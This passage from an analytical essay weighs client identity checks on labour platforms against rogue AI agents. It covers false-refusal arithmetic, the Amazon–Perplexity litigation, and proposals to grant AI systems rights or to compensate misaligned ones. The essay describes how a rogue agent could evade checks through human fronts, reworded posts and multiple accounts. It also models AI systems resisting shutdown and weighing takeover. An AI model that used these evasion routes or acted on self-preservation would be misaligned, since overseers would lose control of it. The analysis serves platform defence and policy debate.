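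The people who help the agent can still be deterred. American company-formation firms became less likely to offer anonymous companies when an email mentioned the IRS, and the mention would presumably have the same effect if an AI system had written the email. People who host laptops or lend a passport also risk prison, whoever is paying them. Punishment therefore has to work through the agent's helpers, but it will deter only those who know or could guess that they are helping with something illegal, so it won't do much about errands that look innocent.

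### No body and no legal identity

The drug sellers in these studies could post parcels, the SIM-farm operators could buy and handle SIM cards, and the North Koreans could show their faces on video calls. Each could also use a real name if a false one failed. An AI agent can do none of this itself, so it needs either a person to do it or a good enough forgery.

A check that asks only for an email address or a phone code is no obstacle to an AI agent, because vendors already sell both to anyone who pays. The company-formation firms that asked for no identification would have been no obstacle either. An agent is at a real disadvantage when a check requires a live person with a document. Every model failed this kind of check in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of early 2025, though better forgeries may have reduced the disadvantage since.

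The North Korean workers are the best guide to how an AI agent would respond to tighter checks, because they also couldn't use their own names and were mostly out of reach of American courts. When employers tightened their checks, the workers paid Americans to lend them addresses and bank accounts. An agent would probably do the same, but it would start in a weaker position than a government with money, experienced recruiters and thousands of skilled workers. It might have to find its first helper with no money and nobody to vouch for it.

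## What the checks cost legitimate agents, their users and workers

Checks aimed at agents that have no one to vouch for them also burden the owners of legitimate agents. An insurer might use an agent to find someone to photograph a roof, and a software firm might use one to recruit strangers to test its app. A landlord in another city might have an agent send someone to read a meter, and a person who can't leave home might have one find somebody to collect a prescription. If checks delayed these tasks by a week, it would be a nuisance for the landlord but could be dangerous for the person who needs the medicine.

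Nobody seems to have measured how much identity checks burden clients like these. The nearest evidence comes from banks and from people who open accounts online.

### Money, delay and abandoned sign-ups

Manual work against financial crime accounts for up to 5% of banks' total costs, according to BCG, a consultancy that advises banks on reducing costs. BCG says banks hope to use AI to cut costs by up to half. Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules hardly affect criminal finances and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what authorities recover.

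A labour platform can buy identity checks one at a time, so it wouldn't need a compliance department like a bank's. Stripe has charged American businesses $1.50 to compare an identity document with a selfie. That is 15% of the price of a single $10 errand but under 1% of the total for a client who posts 20, so the fee is proportionally highest for people who hire once.

Delay may matter more than the fee. An agent can post a job at three in the morning, but it can't take a live selfie for its owner, so the job is on hold until the owner wakes up. If the job is to photograph storm damage before roofers cover it, the owner may no longer want it by the time the platform finishes the check.

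Some clients will give up rather than complete the checks. In a 2022 survey by Signicat, a company that sells identity checks, 68% of European consumers said they had abandoned an application for a financial product in the past year. That is the share of people who gave up at least once, not the share of applications abandoned, and some may have given up for reasons other than identity checks, such as the price. The figure still suggests that a platform should count the clients who leave as well as those it turns away.

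### People who fail the check

The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries. Labour platforms already shut many of them out as workers. Client verification would also stop them from hiring, along with people whose passports have expired or were issued by a country that the platform doesn't serve.

Workers with the right documents can still fail an identity check. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to the app in 2021 after its face-matching check failed to recognise his selfies. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, and received a payout in 2024. His case shows why an average error rate can mislead. If a check wrongly rejects legitimate workers 1% of the time, every worker could be failing one check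 in a hundred, or one worker in a hundred could be failing every check and unable to work.

People who pass the check worry instead about what happens to their documents. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside customer service firm. The users had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Appeals help people whom a check has wrongly refused, but they also give a company a reason to keep the photos.

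The harm from a leak varies widely. A woman who has left a violent partner might have an agent hire someone to move her furniture. Her card company already knows her name, but a platform that stored a copy of her passport with her new address would create a record that could lead him to her if it leaked.

### A hundred malicious jobs in a million

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that clients post 1,000,000 commissions on a platform and 100 of them are malicious. A check that catches 90% of the malicious commissions and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones would stop 90 malicious commissions and refuse 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 for each one it stops. Without other evidence, a refused commission is therefore almost certainly legitimate.

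In general, the number of false refusals for each malicious commission stopped is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,c}$$

where b is the share of commissions that are malicious, f is the share of legitimate ones that the check refuses, and c is the share of malicious ones that it catches. When b is tiny, even an excellent check refuses mostly honest people. Raising c from 90% to 100% would only lower the ratio from 111 to 100.

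The platform can do much better by checking fewer commissions, if it picks the riskiest ones. Suppose 50,000 of the commissions fall into high-risk categories, such as opening accounts or approaching a named person, and these include 80 of the 100 malicious ones.

| Commissions checked | Malicious ones stopped | Legitimate ones refused | Refused for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
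| 50,000 high-risk ones, 80 of them malicious | 72 | 499 | 7 |
| The same categories after half of the 80 reword their posts | 36 | 500 | 14 |
| 50,000 chosen at random | 4 or 5 | 500 | 111 |

Checking only high-risk jobs cuts false refusals by 95%, but it lets 28 malicious commissions through instead of 10. Checking a random sample causes as many false refusals per malicious commission caught as checking everybody, so the targeted check does better only because it uses knowledge of where the malicious jobs are. A rogue agent that learned the high-risk categories could reword its posts to avoid them. It may not need to, since a request to photograph a building would probably count as low-risk.

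Workers lose money too. At $25 a job, the median price in the February study of RentAHuman, the 9,999 false refusals would cost workers about $250,000, and the 499 in the high-risk categories about $12,500. The true loss would be smaller, because some clients would find a better document and post again. If checking everybody also drove away a tenth of legitimate clients, and they would have posted as many jobs each as the others, workers would lose about another $2.5 million, ten times the loss from false refusals.

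The platform could have staff review each refusal. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 refusals would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Most honest clients would then face a delay of a day or two instead of losing the job, though a malicious client would also get a second chance to win approval with a false explanation.

The number of legitimate jobs a check refuses for each abusive one it stops depends on the assumed base rate of abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar classified 35 of 303 RentAHuman posts as abusive, or nearly 12%. At that rate, the same check would stop about 12 abusive posts for every legitimate one it refused. If rogue agents posted only one job in a million, it would refuse about 11,000 legitimate jobs for each one it stopped. A platform would therefore find it much easier to justify checking clients as a measure against ordinary fraud, and any effect on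 rogue agents would come with little extra burden.

### Small developers and agents run at home

Getting a platform's approval takes a small developer about as much time as a large one. If it takes two hours per platform, a hobbyist whose agent uses 50 sites spends 100 hours on approvals, the same as a company with a million users. Someone who runs an agent at home, perhaps to keep private files off other people's servers, also has no company to sign the agent's requests. A platform that accepts only signatures from well-known AI companies would block that agent even if its user were honest.

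Some groups that speak for such users and developers have sided with the AI company Perplexity in the main court case about which agents a website must admit. In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting the company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open AI models, joined the brief.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the power to refuse

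Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site. An agent that obeyed both rules couldn't shop in a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant.

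Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stay off Amazon's site, but an appeals court paused the order eight days later, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it mattered that the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court left open claims based on contract and said the result might be different for a more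 autonomous agent. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the ruling stood. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the opinion's warning that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

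The case continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed a new complaint in September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about work done by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, dismissed parts of the suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on the path that the assistant's traffic took, so the mobile claims may have survived because that path is different on a phone.

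Meanwhile Amazon blocked another agent without going to court. In September, customers who sent Meta's assistant Muse to shop there began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Amazon also argued that services which buy from other businesses should do so openly and accept a refusal, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant couldn't see people's passwords.

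Amazon's comparison is somewhat persuasive, since a labour platform might have good reasons to exclude an agent that stores passwords or sends workers ten messages a day. But Amazon also has money at stake. It argued in the Perplexity case that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A platform can have both a real security concern and a commercial motive, and outsiders will struggle to tell which one led to a block.

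The dispute is a bad sign for voluntary agent identifiers. The label that would make an agent accountable also lets websites exclude it, so a developer who expects exclusion has a reason to leave it off. Labour platforms could encourage honest agents to identify themselves by promising them the same access as human clients and refusing only individual jobs or misbehaving owners.

The August ruling also gives developers a legal reason to route an agent's activity through its user's computer, where it looks much like the user's own activity. That makes it harder for a platform to detect the software but no harder to find the user, because the agent still uses the user's account.

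### Lawful trade as an alternative to hiding

So far, blocking AI agents has hurt only people and companies. Perplexity's assistant, for example, owns nothing and gains nothing from a sale. A future AI system with its own goals might itself lose from a block, and some legal scholars think that excluding it from lawful trade would make it more dangerous.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. It considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have at least moderate power. Under current law such a system is its developer's property, and the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it as soon as a better one is available. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each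 side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

They argue that threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off is little better, since humans could later break the promise, and it benefits the system only at their expense. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and neither could keep trading after destroying the other.

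Some invented numbers show how this works. Let peace be worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack 4, being the victim of one 0, and open conflict 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. Now suppose that trade raises the value of peace to 10. A side that thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability q does better to stay peaceful itself if

$$10q > 4q + (1-q)$$

which is true when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. If barriers to trade cut the value of peace to 5, q has to be above 50%. Mutual attack remains a possible outcome even with trade, and Salib and Goldstein accept this. They think that granting the rights would also signal that humans intend to cooperate.

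On this view, if only people and companies may hire, an AI system with its own goals has no honest way to get even a photograph taken. It would have to hire through a human who hid its role, even if the task were harmless and it wanted to pay a fair price. Identity checks need not have this effect, as long as the system can truthfully give some identity. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems comprehensive privacy rights and any right to copy or improve themselves, so their proposal seems compatible with a register of AI systems that trade. A system that could lawfully earn and keep money might also follow the rules to avoid losing that money or the chance to earn more.

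An obvious objection to giving AI systems these rights is that money helps with a takeover. Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights would let AI systems amass wealth, but argue that if the rights affect a system's behaviour at all, the expected effect is good. However, with the toy numbers, if years of trading made a surprise attack worth 12 to the system instead of 4, peace at 10 would no longer be its best choice, even if it were certain that humans would stay peaceful. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein, proposing that AI systems should have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they run on. One of the best uses of identity checks is to let a cloud provider cut off a customer who turns out to be a rogue agent, and this right would prevent that.

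Others would pay AI systems without giving them control of the money. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes rewarding an AI system that admits to being misaligned, perhaps with computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cares about, and paying far more once humans are safe. It opposes giving a system free control of resources that it could use in a takeover. On its account, the system cooperates if

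$$U_c\,p_h > (U_t - U_c)\,p_d$$

where U_c is the value to the system of the compensation, U_t is the value of an AI takeover, p_d is the chance that its defection makes humans lose, and p_h is the chance that humans win, best read as their chance even if it defects. Rearranged, the compensation has to be worth more than a fraction p_d/(p_h + p_d) of a takeover. If p_h is 90% and p_d is 1%, about 1.1% is enough. If free use of money and hired helpers raised p_d to 20% and lowered p_h to 71%, the system would want about 22%.

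This freedom makes cooperation more attractive in Salib and Goldstein's model but more expensive under the compensation proposal. The two proposals differ mainly on how much a promise from humans is worth. Salib and Goldstein prefer many small contracts, which courts can enforce, to one enormous promise that nobody can enforce. The compensation proposal acknowledges that credible promises are hard to make and suggests honouring small ones early to build trust. A compromise might let an AI system earn money and choose what to buy, while a named person or company approves each payment. The system could then commission the photograph openly, but not a hundred errands that nobody had reviewed.

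No experiment has tested whether AI systems behave better when they can trade. The Perplexity dispute shows that a company may hide its agent when openness leads to a block, but the people involved were human executives with a product to sell. The argument that trade improves behavior also matters little for present agents, which have no property to lose. It does little to justify dropping client verification now, but it is a good reason to avoid rules that would permanently prevent an AI system from identifying itself as a client.

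### Cheaper ways to check

Banks already vary their checks by risk, and the FATF's international standards allow simpler checks for low-risk customers. A labour platform could do the same. It could let anyone post a few small jobs and ask for proof of identity before a job that involves accounts, money or a named person, so most honest clients would never have to show a passport.

An agent can avoid the checks by spreading its jobs over several accounts. If each account allowed five unchecked jobs, 100 jobs would take 20 accounts, and American phone verifications for all of them would cost about five dollars at the prices in the Cambridge index. The platform would do better to count jobs by payment card than by account. It should also look at the jobs together, since requests for photographs of ten substations are a reason to ask questions even if each job is harmless by itself.

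Verifying owners instead of agents or jobs cuts the cost again. If the million commissions came from 50,000 owners who each posted 20, checking every owner once at $1.50 would cost $75,000, compared with $1.5 million for checking every job. A 1% error rate would still block about 10,000 legitimate jobs, but these would belong to only 500 people, each of whom could restore all 20 of their jobs with one successful appeal. Owner checks also suit small developers, because a hobbyist can prove who they are without any AI company's approval. The platform would still have to monitor each account in case its owner was fronting for an AI system.

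Platforms could reduce the privacy risk by accepting proofs that reveal little about the client. Under EU law, member states must offer their residents a digital identity wallet around the end of 2026. A wallet can confirm a single fact, such as the holder's age, without sharing the whole document. If a labour platform accepted similar proofs from clients, it would have no passport scans for thieves to steal. But the issuer would have to keep clients' names so that they could be traced, and thieves would target it instead. One well-guarded issuer is probably safer than fifty platforms that each store scans, but it would gain some of the power to exclude people that Amazon has now.

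| Design | Cost it reduces most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checks tiered by risk | False refusals and abandoned sign-ups | Harmless-looking jobs and multiple accounts |
| One check per owner | Fees, repeated delay and the burden on small developers | A human front can cover many jobs |
| Proofs that reveal little | Privacy loss and damage from breaches | Tracing depends on an issuer that keeps the name |

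These designs do little to help people without documents. A platform could let a verified client vouch for a neighbour who has none, and suspend both if something went wrong. A person acting as a front for a rogue agent could vouch for the agent in the same way, so the platform would need to limit how many people each client could vouch for.
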